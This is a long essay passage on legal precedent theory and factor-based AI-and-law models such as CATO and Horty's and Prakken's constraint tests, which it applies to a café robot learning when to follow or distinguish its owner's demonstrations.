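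It isn't obvious why a court should follow a decision it thinks wrong. Predictability is a better argument than fairness, because people can plan around decisions that courts will repeat, whereas treating one person badly is no reason to treat the next one badly too. Fairness has more force where the law could reasonably have gone either way. For example, when someone innocently buys stolen goods, both the buyer and the original owner have a good claim, and legal systems differ on who keeps the goods. Once a court has favored one side, it would be arbitrary to favor the other in the next such case.

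### Distinguishing and overruling

The encyclopedia's main example concerns a trustee, who holds property on behalf of another person, the beneficiary. The trustee wrongly gives the property away, and the beneficiary sues the recipient to get it back. Three facts favour the beneficiary: the recipient received trust property, the transfer was a breach of trust, and the recipient paid nothing. Other facts favour the recipient, who acted in good faith and got the property from someone with the legal power to transfer it. The court rules that the first three facts are enough and orders the recipient to return the property. Those three facts form the *ratio decidendi*, or ratio, the part of the decision that binds later courts.

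Now suppose a later recipient also got trust property for nothing, but then used it as security for a loan. A court may let her keep it by ruling that someone who receives trust property in breach of trust, pays nothing, and then relies on having it to her own disadvantage does not have to return it. The beneficiary can still claim its value from the trustee.

Such a ruling must meet two formal limits. It must be narrower than the earlier ratio, keeping all of its conditions and adding to them. It must also support the result of the earlier case. Suppose the property in the first case was a block of shares, and the later court is considering four grounds for letting the new recipient win.

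| Ground for a different result | True of the first case? | Within the limits? |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient used the property as security for a loan | no | yes |
| The recipient acted in good faith | yes | no |
| The property is land | no | yes |
| The recipient has a missing tooth | no | yes |

Good faith fails as a ground for distinguishing the cases because the first recipient also acted in good faith and still lost. Accepting it now would imply that the first court was wrong. The missing tooth comes from *Reasoning by Precedent* (Stevens, 2018), which describes a cruel parent who rewards one child for cleaning her room and punishes the other for the same thing. The parent insists this is consistent because one of the children has a missing tooth. The formal limits only test for consistency, so a court also needs a view about which differences are reasons to decide cases differently.

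Overruling is a separate power that removes a precedent's binding force because a court has concluded that the precedent was wrong. Only some courts can overrule, and they usually need a stronger reason than ordinary disagreement. From the late nineteenth century until 1966, the House of Lords, then England's highest court, held that it could not overrule even its own decisions. Even the lowest court, however, can distinguish a decision of the highest. An overruling normally changes the law for past events as well as future ones. When a court distinguishes a precedent, the precedent stays in force, and lawyers tend to think of the distinction as having always been part of the law.

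A judge who can't overrule a precedent may try to distinguish it from nearly every later case. Leggatt recounts Lord Denning saying that an earlier House of Lords decision about a paint shop might bind the House if there was another such paint shop anywhere, but that it bound nobody for anything else. A retrieval policy with a very strict distance threshold similarly follows each demonstration only in situations that are almost identical.

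### The snail in the ginger beer

To know whether a precedent covers a new case, a court has to know the precedent's ratio. Judges rarely write this out, and when they do, later courts don't have to accept the exact wording. The later courts work out the ratio from the whole judgment and have to decide how general to make it.

The standard illustration is *Donoghue v Stevenson*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* call the landmark case in the English law of negligence. A woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail. She had no contract with the manufacturer, but in 1932 the House of Lords held that, on those assumed facts, the manufacturer was liable to her. The bottle can be described in several ways, and the range of later cases the precedent covers depends on which description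 is used.

| What the manufacturer made | A later case the ratio would cover |
|---|---|
| A bottle of ginger beer | another snail in another bottle |
| A beverage | broken glass in a carton of milk |
| A consumable | a contaminated tin of soup |
| An article for human use | a shirt that burns the skin |
| Anything that can injure if carelessly made | a lift that falls |

All five descriptions are true. Lawyers choose between them mainly by reading the court's reasoning, which tends to support one level of generality over the others but sometimes leaves the level unclear.

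Demonstrations have the same problem. What the café owner carried to the sink can be described as a white mug, a mug, a piece of crockery, or something a customer had finished with. Under the last description, the recording also covers yesterday's newspaper, which doesn't belong in the sink. Caputo points out in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2025) that the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart used a demonstration as an example, in which a father shows his son what to do by taking off his hat before entering a church. The boy can't tell from the act alone which of its features to copy.

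#### Goodhart's material facts

One obvious method is to look for the rule the judge stated, but *Ratio Decidendi and Rules of Law* lists reasons this can fail. The judgment may state no rule, or one that is too wide or too narrow, and several appeal judges may each state rules unrelated to one another.

In 1930 the legal scholar Arthur Goodhart proposed looking instead at the facts the judge treated as material, meaning necessary for the result. He would have counted every recorded fact in a decision without a written opinion as material unless it was irrelevant on its face. A demonstration also comes without a written opinion, so on this approach the owner's first recording would cover only empty white mugs on the left of tables where nobody is sitting. The robot could extend it to blue mugs only if it already knew that colour was irrelevant, which is what it was trying to find out.

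Critics such as Julius Stone object that the same fact can be described in different ways. In the trust case it was material that the recipient hadn't paid, which could mean that she gave nothing, less than a reasonable price, or less than the best open-market price. If a later recipient pays a reasonable £8,000 for shares that could have fetched £10,000, only the last description brings her within the precedent, and there is no principled way to choose a description without the first court's own account of its ruling. Lawyers also usually identify the ratio with that ruling rather than with a bare list of facts. Courts would still need to distinguish cases under Goodhart's method, because the recipient who borrowed against the property shares all the material facts of the first case.

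Lücke considers Goodhart's theory the best explanation of the ratio so far, but finds both "material" and "facts" ambiguous. Lücke takes the facts to be the particular facts of the old case, which later courts extend by analogy, and counts a fact as material if it is important for justifying the decision. This reading is more plausible but less useful for imitation, because the ratio then depends on a justification that the demonstrator didn't record.

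### What a precedent supplies

Theorists disagree about what binds a later court once it has read the precedent correctly. Leggatt reports that the philosopher Ronald Dworkin labelled the main alternatives "precedent as edict" and "precedent as example". The later court is bound by what the earlier judges said on the edict view, and by what they did on the example view. Demonstrators usually say nothing, so most demonstrations can only be precedents in the example sense.

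#### A rule

Joseph Raz, Larry Alexander and Frederick Schauer have defended versions of the edict view, in which a precedent lays down a rule much as a statute does. On this view, the trust case would establish that anyone who receives trust property in breach of trust without paying for it must return it.

Distinguishing is hard to explain on this account. The rule clearly covers the recipient who took out the loan, yet the court may let her keep the property. Defenders can reply that the later court has amended the rule within the two formal limits. But then the lowest court can amend the highest court's rules, and it is hard to see why a legal system would allow that. Judges also distinguish cases as easily as they follow them, although changing a rule ought to need more justification than applying it. A court could not solve the problem by listing every exception in advance, because,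 as Stevens notes, reading such a rule could take as long as deciding the case without it.

Some rule theorists have tried to restrict the later court's power to amend the rule. They have proposed letting it add only the exceptions that the earlier court would have added, or adopting a presumption against distinguishing. Either restriction would make the account tidier, but courts observe neither in practice.

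Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin accept that their strict version of the account can't explain distinguishing, and conclude that courts should stop doing it. Rigoni (2014), in *Common-Law Judicial Reasoning and Analogy*, reports their argument that the formal limits are illusory, because a judge whose preferred rule breaks them can always write an equivalent one that doesn't. Their proposal would make precedents more predictable, but a café robot that had the rule "clear empty mugs" and couldn't distinguish would clear the mug of a customer who is waiting for a refill.

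#### An underlying principle

A second group of theorists holds that the justification for a decision is what binds later courts. This view has a long history in England. Leggatt quotes Lord Mansfield, an eighteenth-century chief justice, saying that "precedents serve to illustrate principles". The view also makes distinguishing easy to explain, because a court may depart from a precedent when the reason for the old decision doesn't apply to the new facts. On this view, the robot can leave the customer's empty mug on the table because the owner cleared mugs that people had finished with, and this customer hasn't finished.

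In Dworkin's version, as Caputo describes it, the judge first discards any interpretation that doesn't fit the most important past cases or that states no principle of justice. The judge then chooses the remaining one that shows the law as a whole in its best moral light. For Dworkin, taking off one's hat gets its meaning from the value it serves, courtesy, and a different act might serve courtesy somewhere else. A robot that had learned the value could therefore act well in places where copying the act would be rude. But Dworkin conceded that each judge develops a fairly individual working conception of the law, which an observer can describe only by rules of thumb. That makes the method hard to specify for a machine.

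The trust case shows a weakness in the account. One reason for the original decision was that nobody can transfer a greater interest than they have, and this applies equally to the recipient who took out the loan. If she wins, it is because her reliance on the gift outweighs that reason. Courts often distinguish precedents using considerations that were not part of the earlier justification. It is also hard to explain on this account why courts must follow or distinguish a precedent only when the new facts fall within its ratio, since a principle can apply well beyond the ratio.

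#### A decision on the balance of reasons

Lamond (2005) argues in *Do Precedents Create Rules?* that a precedent is a decision about which side had the stronger reasons in a particular case, and that later courts must treat that decision as correct. On this view, the trust case establishes that the three facts in the beneficiary's favour outweighed everything on the recipient's side, including good faith.

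This account needs no separate explanation of distinguishing. A later court may reach a different result because of a reason the first court never weighed, such as reliance on the gift, but not because of a reason it did weigh, since that would mean the first court had weighed it wrongly. The account also explains why judgments set out so many facts that don't appear in the ratio, since the court weighed those facts too.

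A later judge who thinks the precedent was wrong from the start may seize on any new difference to distinguish it, for instance that the property is now land. Lamond would have the judge ask whether the new fact makes a better case against the earlier result than the original facts did by themselves. If land raises no special considerations in this context, the judge must follow the precedent. This test would also rule out distinguishing on the basis of the missing tooth, which the formal limits allow. It depends on judges being able to compare reasons in this way, and Alexander doubts that they generally can.

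Of the three accounts, Lamond's fits the practice of distinguishing best. However, Lamond also wrote the encyclopedia entry that compares them, and McBride (2018), in *No Reasons*, argues that Lamond's 2005 article misdescribes Raz's account in important ways. The camps may also differ less than they appear to. Stevens classes Lamond's account as a rule account with rules that new reasons can defeat, and John Horty and others have built formal models of precedent on the same idea.

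### Precedent and analogy

Courts also use cases that don't bind them. If the new facts fall outside every ratio, a lawyer can still argue that the case resembles an old one and deserves the same result. These arguments vary in strength. If the law lets people consent to tattoos, that strongly supports letting them consent to decorative branding, because the two are so alike. Whether two things are alike depends on the legal issue. A knife is like a gun if the issue concerns weapons, and like a teaspoon if it concerns cutlery.

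A court that dislikes a precedent must still follow it where it applies, but doesn't have to extend it by analogy. For example, English law long exempted husbands from the crime of raping their wives. In the twentieth century, more and more lawyers saw the exemption as outdated and wrong, and nobody proposed extending it to unmarried couples.

Schauer's (2007) *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy* centers on this difference. A person who reasons by analogy selects one case from many candidates because it helps with the decision at hand. A precedent constrains even a judge who disagrees with it, and when the match is obvious, the judge can't choose a more agreeable case instead. By this standard, retrieval is a form of analogy, because the agent uses whichever demonstrations score highest and doesn't have to follow any that score low.

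#### Whether analogy is reasoning at all

Alexander and Sherwin think that analogy doesn't really help judges decide cases, because the judge still has to decide which similarities matter. If the judge chooses them by intuition, prejudice may influence the choice, and nothing in the old case prevents that. If the judge uses a general rule instead, that rule is enough to decide the new case, and the comparison adds nothing.

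Like Goodman, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts that everything resembles everything else in infinitely many ways, and he says that analogy therefore depends on "an apparatus that it is unable to produce". But as Caputo explains, Sunstein still values analogy because people who disagree about morality in general can often agree about a particular case and a modest principle that explains it. For example, they might agree that an internet service should treat children differently from adults without agreeing why. Over time, such judgments form a network that people can use to test new ones.

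Scott Brewer, another defender of analogy, tries to supply the missing account of relevance. He argues that relevance depends on what the judge is trying to decide, and that the judge needs a rationale explaining why the shared features justify the same result. This gives analogy a reasoned basis, but it also concedes much of Alexander and Sherwin's argument because, as Stevens points out, Brewer explains relevance by asking whether a rule derived from the comparison is justifiable.

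Rigoni replies that the objections apply equally to rules. A judge who extracts a rule from a long judgment also has to choose one meaning from many, partly by a skill that is hard to put into words. A method isn't arbitrary just because the person using it can't state it. A fielder who can't explain how to catch a fly ball is still using a better method than one who runs the wrong way. Rigoni also describes legal similarity as a metric, in which the judge could multiply how similar two features are by how relevant they are. This is close to the weighted average used in case-based reasoning, and it also leaves open where the weights come from.

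*Analogy Expertise and Experience* partly answers this by arguing that lawyers do begin by perceiving a similarity, but that their knowledge and training shape what they perceive. An encoder's training shapes its output too, so a learned metric is not suspect merely because nobody wrote it down. It should be judged by what the encoder was trained to do. Lawyers learn to see cases in the categories that the law uses to decide them, while an autoencoder learns only to reconstruct images.

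Comparing cases may be worthwhile even if it can't justify a decision. Sherwin criticizes analogy but argues that looking at old cases broadens judges' perspective and helps them foresee the consequences of a proposed rule. Stevens adds that comparing cases directly makes it easier to notice reasons to distinguish them. A similarity score gives an agent neither benefit, because it reduces the comparison to one number before the agent acts.

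### Two ways to treat a doubtful demonstration

The distinction between theoretical and practical authority applies directly to imitation. Suppose the café robot has grounds for thinking that a half-eaten cake should stay on the table, and puts the chance that clearing it is right at 20%. It then finds a recording of somebody clearing one. If the recording has only theoretical authority, the robot should treat it as evidence. With a demonstrator who does the right thing 90% of the time, the chance that clearing is right becomes

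0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69%

With a tired demonstrator who is right only 60% of the time, it is about 27%, and the robot should leave the cake.

That is a sensible way to use a stranger's recording from a public collection. It isn't enough if the café owner made the recording to tell this robot what to do, because the owner is entitled to decide what happens to the café's cakes. The robot can follow the recording, or distinguish it by pointing to something new, such as a coat on the chair. If it suspects a mistake, it can ask, but it should not overrule the owner by deciding for itself that the owner was wrong.

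Practical authority also explains why a robot should follow demonstrations that settle an arbitrary choice. If the owner always puts clean mugs on the left-hand shelf, the robot should do the same because the staff will look for them there, even if the right-hand shelf would have worked just as well.

Current methods don't reflect this difference. Behaviour cloning treats every recorded action as correct, including the tired demonstrator's. Engineers can give the owner's recordings more weight in training, but that only makes them stronger evidence, and enough conflicting data can still outweigh them. Language-model agents can make the opposite mistake by treating their own past decisions as authoritative. The agents that Xiong and colleagues tested tended to repeat their own stored answers, including wrong ones. People don't normally feel bound by their own past decisions, and use them at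 most as a shortcut to the right answer.

### What courts have around the comparison

Caputo argues that jurisprudence has the same structure as AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values. A judge extends past decisions to a new case much as a model extends patterns in its training data to a new input. Training data is not precedent on Schauer's definition, though, because no single item in it binds the model. Caputo acknowledges that Dworkin's judge rejects interpretations that state no principle of justice, whereas a model in training fits whatever patterns the data contain.

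The article is more persuasive about what is missing from a proposal to guide models with a collection of judged cases. Caputo finds that the proposal has no way to identify which similarities will influence the model, apart from those that experts picked beforehand, so nobody can fully predict how the model will extend the cases. Caputo wants the public to debate which similarities should count and to give reasons, and compares this with Congress's power to tell courts which extension was wrong by passing a law that reverses a decision.

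Legal similarity is also vague, but courts have ways of exposing a bad comparison. The side that would lose if the precedent applied has a strong incentive to find a relevant difference and point it out to the judge. The judge publishes reasons, which a higher court can examine on appeal and later courts can test against new facts. When a robot retrieves a demonstration, nobody argues that it doesn't apply. If the café robot then takes away a customer's coffee, the customer can complain and the owner can record another demonstration. But neither knows which similarity the robot relied on, so the owner has to guess which demonstration would correct the mistake.

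## When a precedent settles a new case: factor-based models

A lawyer who wants a court to depart from a precedent has to point to a relevant difference between the two cases. Since the 1980s, researchers in artificial intelligence and law have tried to define such differences precisely enough for a computer to find them. Their models describe each case by its factors, the features that favour one outcome over the other.

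Most of this work uses American trade-secret law, in which a plaintiff accuses a defendant of misusing confidential business information. It began with HYPO, a system by Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley that generates the arguments good lawyers might make in such a dispute. Its successor, CATO, by Vincent Aleven and Ashley, taught law students to make such arguments. CATO has 26 factors, thirteen for each side. For example, the defendant's having bribed one of the plaintiff's employees favours the plaintiff, and a competitor's being able to work out the secret by taking the product apart (reverse engineering) favours the defendant.

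### How CATO argues from a case

Bench-Capon (2021), in *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions*, discusses two precedents and a new case, each named after one of its features.

| Case | Factors for the plaintiff | Factors for the defendant | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceived | deception, security measures | obtainable elsewhere, told outsiders | plaintiff |
| NoMeasures | bribery | obtainable elsewhere, told outsiders | defendant |
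| Bribed | bribery, security measures | reverse-engineerable, told outsiders | ? |

The plaintiff in Bribed begins by citing a precedent that an earlier plaintiff won. The precedent must share at least one pro-plaintiff factor with Bribed. Of the precedents that do, CATO picks the one with the most factors in common, whichever side they favour. It picks Deceived, because both plaintiffs took security measures and told outsiders about the secret.

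The defendant can distinguish Deceived by pointing out that deception helped the earlier plaintiff and is missing from the new case. The defendant can also point to a new factor in its own favor, which here is that the product is open to reverse engineering. Another option is to cite a counterexample, a precedent with the opposite outcome that matches the new case at least as well as Deceived does. NoMeasures is a counterexample because it shares the bribery and the disclosure to outsiders with the new case.

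The plaintiff may then downplay these distinctions. Bribery can substitute for deception, since both are improper ways to get information. The reverse engineering matters less because the information in Deceived was available elsewhere, which similarly weakened that plaintiff's claim. The plaintiff may also distinguish the counterexample, NoMeasures, because the plaintiff in that case had not protected the secret.

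An extra factor can also cancel a distinction. In *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (Bench-Capon and Atkinson, 2022), a plaintiff who took security measures cites *Bryce*, a real case where such measures were enough to show that the plaintiff had kept the information secret. The defendant objects that this plaintiff, unlike the one in *Bryce*, told outsiders the information. The plaintiff replies that the outsiders had to keep it confidential. The court decides whether that reply is strong enough to cancel the distinction.

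CATO lets one factor substitute for or cancel another only if both fall under the same heading in its hierarchy of factors. Without that restriction, a program could generate the argument that bribery cancels the ease of reverse engineering, although the first concerns the defendant's conduct and the second whether the information was worth protecting.

HYPO and CATO produce these arguments but don't decide which side should win. In *Waiting on Weighting* (1988), Ashley and Rissland explain that HYPO puts off assigning weights to competing factors for as long as possible. That suits a lawyer preparing for both sides, but a robot has to determine whether the precedents already settle what it should do.

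### Horty's two models

The philosopher John Horty developed a test for this, which he presents in his book *The logic of precedent* (2025). The test has two versions.

In the result model, a precedent forces the same outcome in a new case if the new case is at least as strong for that outcome. Let P be the factors that supported the winner in the precedent and C the factors that opposed the winner. Let N⁺ and N⁻ be the factors in the new case that support and oppose the same outcome. The precedent forces the outcome if

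P ⊆ N⁺ and N⁻ ⊆ C

where ⊆ means "is contained in". The new case must have all the old support and no new opposition. It may have extra support, and some of the old opposition may be missing.

The winner may not have needed every factor in P, so the reason model records a reason R, the part of P that the court treated as sufficient. R corresponds to the ratio, and it gives a precise form to Lamond's idea that a precedent is a decision about which side had the stronger reasons. The decision ranks R, and any larger set of supporting factors that includes R, above C and above any part of C.

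A collection of cases is inconsistent if it ranks one set of factors above another and also ranks the second above the first. A consistent collection forces an outcome in a new case if every way of deciding that case for the other side would make the collection inconsistent. *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* therefore presents courts as building up a shared ranking of reasons rather than writing and amending rules.

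The ranking applies to sets of factors, which leaves later courts more freedom than a ranking of single factors would. Horty and Bench-Capon (2012), in *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint*, point out that a reason may outweigh each of two opposing factors in separate cases, yet still be outweighed by the two together.

### Prakken's test for relevant differences

Prakken, in *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint*, reduces all this to a check that a person can do by hand. For a precedent with the proposed outcome,

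relevant differences = (R without N⁺) ∪ (N⁻ without C)

These are the factors in the precedent's reason that the new case lacks, plus the opposing factors that the new case adds. In the result model, R is the whole of P.

Prakken proves that a consistent collection of cases forces an outcome exactly when some precedent with that outcome has no relevant differences from the new case. If a precedent has no such differences, it implies that the new case's supporting factors outweigh all the opposing ones, so the opposite decision would contradict it. If every precedent with that outcome has a relevant difference, a court can decide the other way, giving all the opposing factors as its reason, without contradicting any of those precedents.

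The theorem also greatly reduces the number of comparisons needed. Canavotto notes in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* that applying the definitions directly means comparing every possible set of factors for one side with every possible set for the other. With CATO's thirteen factors on each side, that is 2^26 pairs, or about 67 million. Prakken's test needs only one comparison per precedent.

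Prakken's main example uses the three trade-secret cases above. In the result model, the comparison comes out as follows.

| Proposed winner in Bribed | Precedent | Support that is missing | Opposition that is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff | Deceived | deception | reverse-engineerable |
| Defendant | NoMeasures | obtainable elsewhere | security measures |

Both precedents have relevant differences, so neither outcome is forced and the court is free to decide for either side.

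Suppose the defendant in a fourth case used both deception and bribery against a plaintiff who had taken security measures and told outsiders. Deceived forces a win for the plaintiff. The bribery is new and the information is no longer obtainable elsewhere, but both changes help the plaintiff.

The reason model can settle more cases than the result model. Suppose the court in Deceived had ruled that deception alone was enough, and a new plaintiff told outsiders, took no security measures and fell for a similar deception. The missing measures are a relevant difference in the result model but not in the reason model, so under the reason model this plaintiff must win. A ruling based on deception alone wouldn't help the plaintiff in Bribed, who wasn't deceived.

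Prakken's proofs don't support following whichever precedent has fewer relevant differences. When two precedents with opposite outcomes both differ from the new case, their sets of relevant differences have no members in common, as the table shows. Choosing between the precedents requires a judgement, which they don't supply, about how much each difference matters.

### The café robot's two precedents

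To apply the test to the café robot, someone has to specify which features are factors. Suppose that a mug being empty or unattended is a reason to carry it to the sink, and that a mug being full or attended is a reason to leave it. Colour and position favour neither action, so they are not factors.

The new mug is white, full, on the left and in front of a customer.

| Proposed action | Precedent | Support that is missing | Opposition that is new |
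|---|---|---|---|
| Carry | A (empty, unattended) | empty, unattended | full, attended |
| Leave | B (full, attended) | none | none |

Demonstration B forces the robot to leave the mug, and the robot can distinguish demonstration A on four grounds. A and B had tied on the number of matching features, but two of those matches were colour and position, which no longer count.

By themselves, recordings A and B fixed the action in two of the sixteen possible situations. With the list of factors, A covers every empty, unattended mug and B covers every full, attended one, whatever their colour or position. Together they now fix the action in eight situations and leave the other eight open.

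#### A full mug and an empty chair

In one of the open situations, a customer has gone to fetch sugar and left a full mug behind. Whether B covers this situation depends on why the owner left the blue mug alone and whether an empty chair is itself a reason to carry a mug away.

| The owner's reason in B | Is an empty chair a reason to carry? | Relevant differences | Does B force leaving? |
|---|---|---|---|
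| full and attended | yes | "attended" is missing, "unattended" is new | no |
| full and attended | no | "attended" is missing | no |
| full | yes | "unattended" is new | no |
| full | no | none | yes |

A doesn't force the robot to carry the mug in any of these versions, because the coffee is always a factor against carrying it that was absent from A. In three versions the robot therefore has no precedent that settles the matter, and in the last it must leave the mug. The recording of B is the same throughout, so the difference comes entirely from the stated reason and the list of factors.

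In real judgments, a court's stated reason can make a precedent apply to more cases than the outcome alone would. *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery* concerned the recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade. The plaintiff had taken security measures and had a unique product, but others could easily copy the recipe. The court ruled for the plaintiff and didn't mention uniqueness when it dealt with the copying. Bench-Capon concludes that the security measures alone outweighed the ease of copying. In the result model, a later plaintiff without a unique product couldn't rely on *Mason*, because the missing factor would be a relevant difference.

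Demonstrations rarely come with a stated reason, so the result model is the more cautious choice. It assumes the demonstrator may have needed every factor in favour of the action. It therefore forces fewer outcomes, and the robot will have to ask more often.

#### Whether an absence counts

The empty chair raises a general question about when the absence of a factor favours the other side. In CATO it usually doesn't. The exception is security measures, where CATO has one factor for a plaintiff who took them and another for a plaintiff who took none. A case can have neither factor if the plaintiff's measures were too weak to help the plaintiff but too serious to count as none. According to Prakken, Rissland and Ashley proposed that an absence should count as a factor only if a judge has said in some case that it favours the other side.

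Prakken shows that this choice makes no difference to what the result model forces. The result model does not distinguish a factor that is known to be absent from one that nobody has information about. The reason model does, but this creates a risk for a robot with a poor view. Suppose the owner's reason in A was only that the mug was empty, and a pillar hides the chair. The robot has detected no factor in favour of leaving the mug, so A forces the robot to take it, even if a customer is sitting behind the pillar waiting for a refill. An engineer would need to make the robot check the chair before it applies the test.

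### How the test differs from a distance

A relevant difference between a new case and a precedent favours one side or the other. Suppose a customer is sitting at the table and also holding the full mug by its handle. In an embedding, that extra feature moves the situation further from B, but in the factor model it is one more reason to leave the mug, so B still forces that action. Prakken points out that even HYPO's ranking of precedents by shared factors can't determine which outcome is forced, because it ignores which side each factor favours.

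The factor model has no weights, so no amount of agreement in colour can make up for a relevant difference in fullness, whereas in the weighted distance used earlier it did. The number of factors doesn't matter either, so two supporting factors don't automatically outweigh one opposing factor. Horty and Bench-Capon note that the number partly reflects how the analyst chose to describe the case. For example, an engineer who replaced "attended" with "person in chair" and "coat on chair" would double its influence on a simple distance.

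Finally, the factor test can show that the precedents don't settle the new case. It gives the reason each one falls short, such as "B doesn't apply because nobody is sitting there", which the robot can raise with the owner. A distance threshold shows only that every precedent is too far away. The factor test's result is also easier to predict than the behaviour of the models Caputo discusses, because anyone with the cases and the list of factors can work out in advance which outcomes are forced.

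### Who supplies the factors

These advantages depend on a list of factors that somebody has to write. Judges rarely refer to factors as such. According to Horty and Bench-Capon, CATO's developers found theirs in court decisions and legal treatises, including the Restatement of Torts, a summary of American law. The café owner would have to write one list for mugs and others for plates, newspapers and umbrellas. If the owner forgets to list a saucer on top of a mug, which means "I'm coming back", the test won't take it into account.

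Someone also has to decide which factors are present. A company may have put a lock on the door, but Bench-Capon and Atkinson explain that a court must still judge whether the lock was adequate security. Similarly, a camera may show a centimetre of cold coffee in a mug, but not whether the mug counts as full.

Machines may be able to help recognize factors. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) had language models write and label nearly 8,000 short passages, most of them built around one of CATO's 26 factors. They then trained simple classifiers to detect each factor from the internal activity of three small open language models. For every factor and model, the best classifier ranked a passage with the factor above one without it at least 99.8% of the time.

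A program that only counted words and word pairs did almost as well, so the result doesn't show that the models represent the legal idea separately from the usual wording. Real cases also mix several factors. And the experiment took its list of factors from CATO, so it tested whether a model can recognise factors that experts had already chosen.

### Matters of degree

Many relevant features come in degrees. HYPO represented these as dimensions, which are ranges of values ordered by how much they favour each side. For example, a plaintiff who told twenty outsiders about a secret has a weaker claim than one who told ten. In the result model with dimensions, a precedent forces the same outcome in a new case if the new case favours that outcome at least as much as the precedent did on every dimension.

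Prakken illustrates this with tax residence. A court finds that someone who spent 30 months abroad and earned 60% of her income there has changed her tax residence. The next taxpayer spent 24 months abroad and earned 75% of his income there. His shorter stay is a relevant difference, so under the result model the precedent doesn't settle his case. If the court had ruled that 12 months and 60% were enough, the precedent would force the same outcome for him.

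The right outcome is less clear if the court's rule mentions only the 12 months. Prakken's own model then leaves out income, so it forces a change of residence for someone who earned only 50% abroad. He accepts that a court might want to treat the lower income as an exception. Rigoni's approach allows this by fixing the values at which a dimension starts to favour each side, for instance 18 months or more for a change of residence and 6 months or less against it. Prakken objects that these values often depend on context, whereas it is usually obvious which direction favours which side.

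A café owner would probably find Prakken's version easier to use. The owner may not know how many centimetres of coffee make a mug worth leaving, but more coffee is a stronger reason to leave it. With that ordering alone, B forces the robot to leave any attended mug that is at least as full as the blue one. For a half-full mug, the robot would need another precedent or a statement from the owner that half a mug is enough.

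### Factors that support other factors

The models so far go straight from factors to an outcome, but courts usually decide smaller questions first. In a trade-secret case, the court asks whether the information was a trade secret and whether the defendant misappropriated it. Bench-Capon recommends comparing cases one issue at a time. The defendant in *Mason* broke a confidence and the defendant in Bribed paid an employee, but this difference doesn't affect whether the information was a trade secret. If the cases were compared as a whole, the defendant in Bribed could use the difference to avoid being bound by *Mason*.

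Canavotto and Horty, in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*, go further and let precedents apply to any conclusion between the basic factors and the outcome. They imagine two parents, Jo and Jack, who treat each other's decisions about ice cream as precedents. Their daughter Emma has folded her clothes and handed in her homework, but she has also thrown toys on the floor and been inattentive in class. Jo reasons that Emma tidied her room and therefore behaved well at home, and that her good behaviour at home outweighs her misbehaviour at school, so Emma gets ice cream.

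Then Max asks Jack for some. Max has made his bed but interrupted his teacher. He and Emma have no basic factors in common, so Jack is free to refuse under a model without intermediate factors. But Max's actions count as good behavior at home and bad behavior at school, and Jo has already ranked the first above the second. Under a model that includes these intermediate factors, Jack must follow Jo's decision and say yes.

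Intermediate factors can also free a later decision-maker from a precedent. Suppose Emma folded her clothes, handed in her homework and was inattentive, and Jo gave her ice cream for tidying her room. Max has folded his clothes and been inattentive, but he hasn't handed in any homework. If we record only that folding clothes outweighed inattention, Max must get ice cream too. But Emma's inattention didn't count as misbehaviour because she had handed in her homework. Canavotto and Horty call the homework an enabler because it allows another reason to succeed without itself being a reason for ice cream. The full record therefore leaves Jack free to refuse Max ice cream.

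In *The Role of Intermediate Factors in Explaining Precedential Constraint* (2023), Bench-Capon agrees that Jack should be free in this second case, but would justify this by including the homework in Emma's reason. He disagrees about the first case because two factors under the same heading can differ in strength, and interrupting a teacher may be worse than daydreaming.

Bench-Capon gives a legal example. In *Mason*, security measures outweighed the possibility of reverse engineering. In *MBL v. Diekman*, competitors' existing knowledge of the information outweighed security measures. If both opposing factors count as "the information was available", *Mason* would have forced the court to decide *MBL* for the plaintiff, but the court decided it for the defendant. Bench-Capon would use intermediate factors to explain decisions but not to constrain them.

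A 2025 reply by Prakken and van Woerkom, *Defending the Hierarchical Result Models of Precedential Constraint*, treats the intermediate factors as dimensions. If interrupting a teacher is worse behaviour than inattention, the difference is relevant and the parents may refuse. If both children had only been inattentive, and the second had behaved at least as well at home, the precedent would still require the parents to agree.

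This answers the objection about strength, but someone now has to rank the basic factors under every intermediate factor. For a robot, that may be worth the effort. "The customer has finished" could be an intermediate factor, supported by an empty mug or by a crumpled napkin on a plate. The recording of the empty mug could then govern the case of a half-eaten cake, even though the two share no basic factors. The robot would also need to know whether a crumpled napkin is as good a sign as an empty mug.

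### Precedents that contradict each other

The theorem for the reason model assumes that the collection is consistent, but real collections often aren't. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) gives a small example.

| Case | For the plaintiff | For the defendant | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | security measures | reverse-engineerable, told outsiders | plaintiff |
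| 2 | security measures, deception | reverse-engineerable | defendant |
| 3 | security measures, deception | reverse-engineerable, told outsiders | ? |

Case 2 was stronger for the plaintiff than case 1, but the plaintiff lost. In the result model, case 1 forces a win for the plaintiff in case 3, while case 2 forces a win for the defendant in the same case.

Di Florio and her colleagues use information about the courts to resolve such conflicts. A decision binds only courts subject to the court that made it, and a later decision by a court with the power to overrule removes an earlier one. A café could adopt similar rules. The owner's recordings would override a trainee's, and new recordings would replace those made before the café bought a dishwasher.

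Canavotto instead studies a suggestion of Horty's that uses only the factors. A new decision may repeat a contradiction that is already in the collection, but it must not add one. She proves that this rule never requires both outcomes at once. Even conflicting precedents can settle a new case. Suppose one court held that a month abroad was too short to change a man's tax residence, although he had a permanent job there. Another court let a woman change hers because of her permanent job abroad, although she too had been away for only a month. A third taxpayer has the same kind of job and has also been away for a month, but he owns a house at home. He must lose, because the first court held that the short stay outweighed the job, which is his only argument, and the woman who won had no house at home.

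Sometimes the rule permits either outcome, as it would if the owner had cleared one full, unattended mug and left another. Canavotto suggests preferring the decision that contradicts fewer precedents, provided it has at least as much support from the other precedents. This approach suits demonstrations less well, because a careless demonstrator who recorded the same mistake many times could outweigh a careful one.

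### When the precedents force nothing

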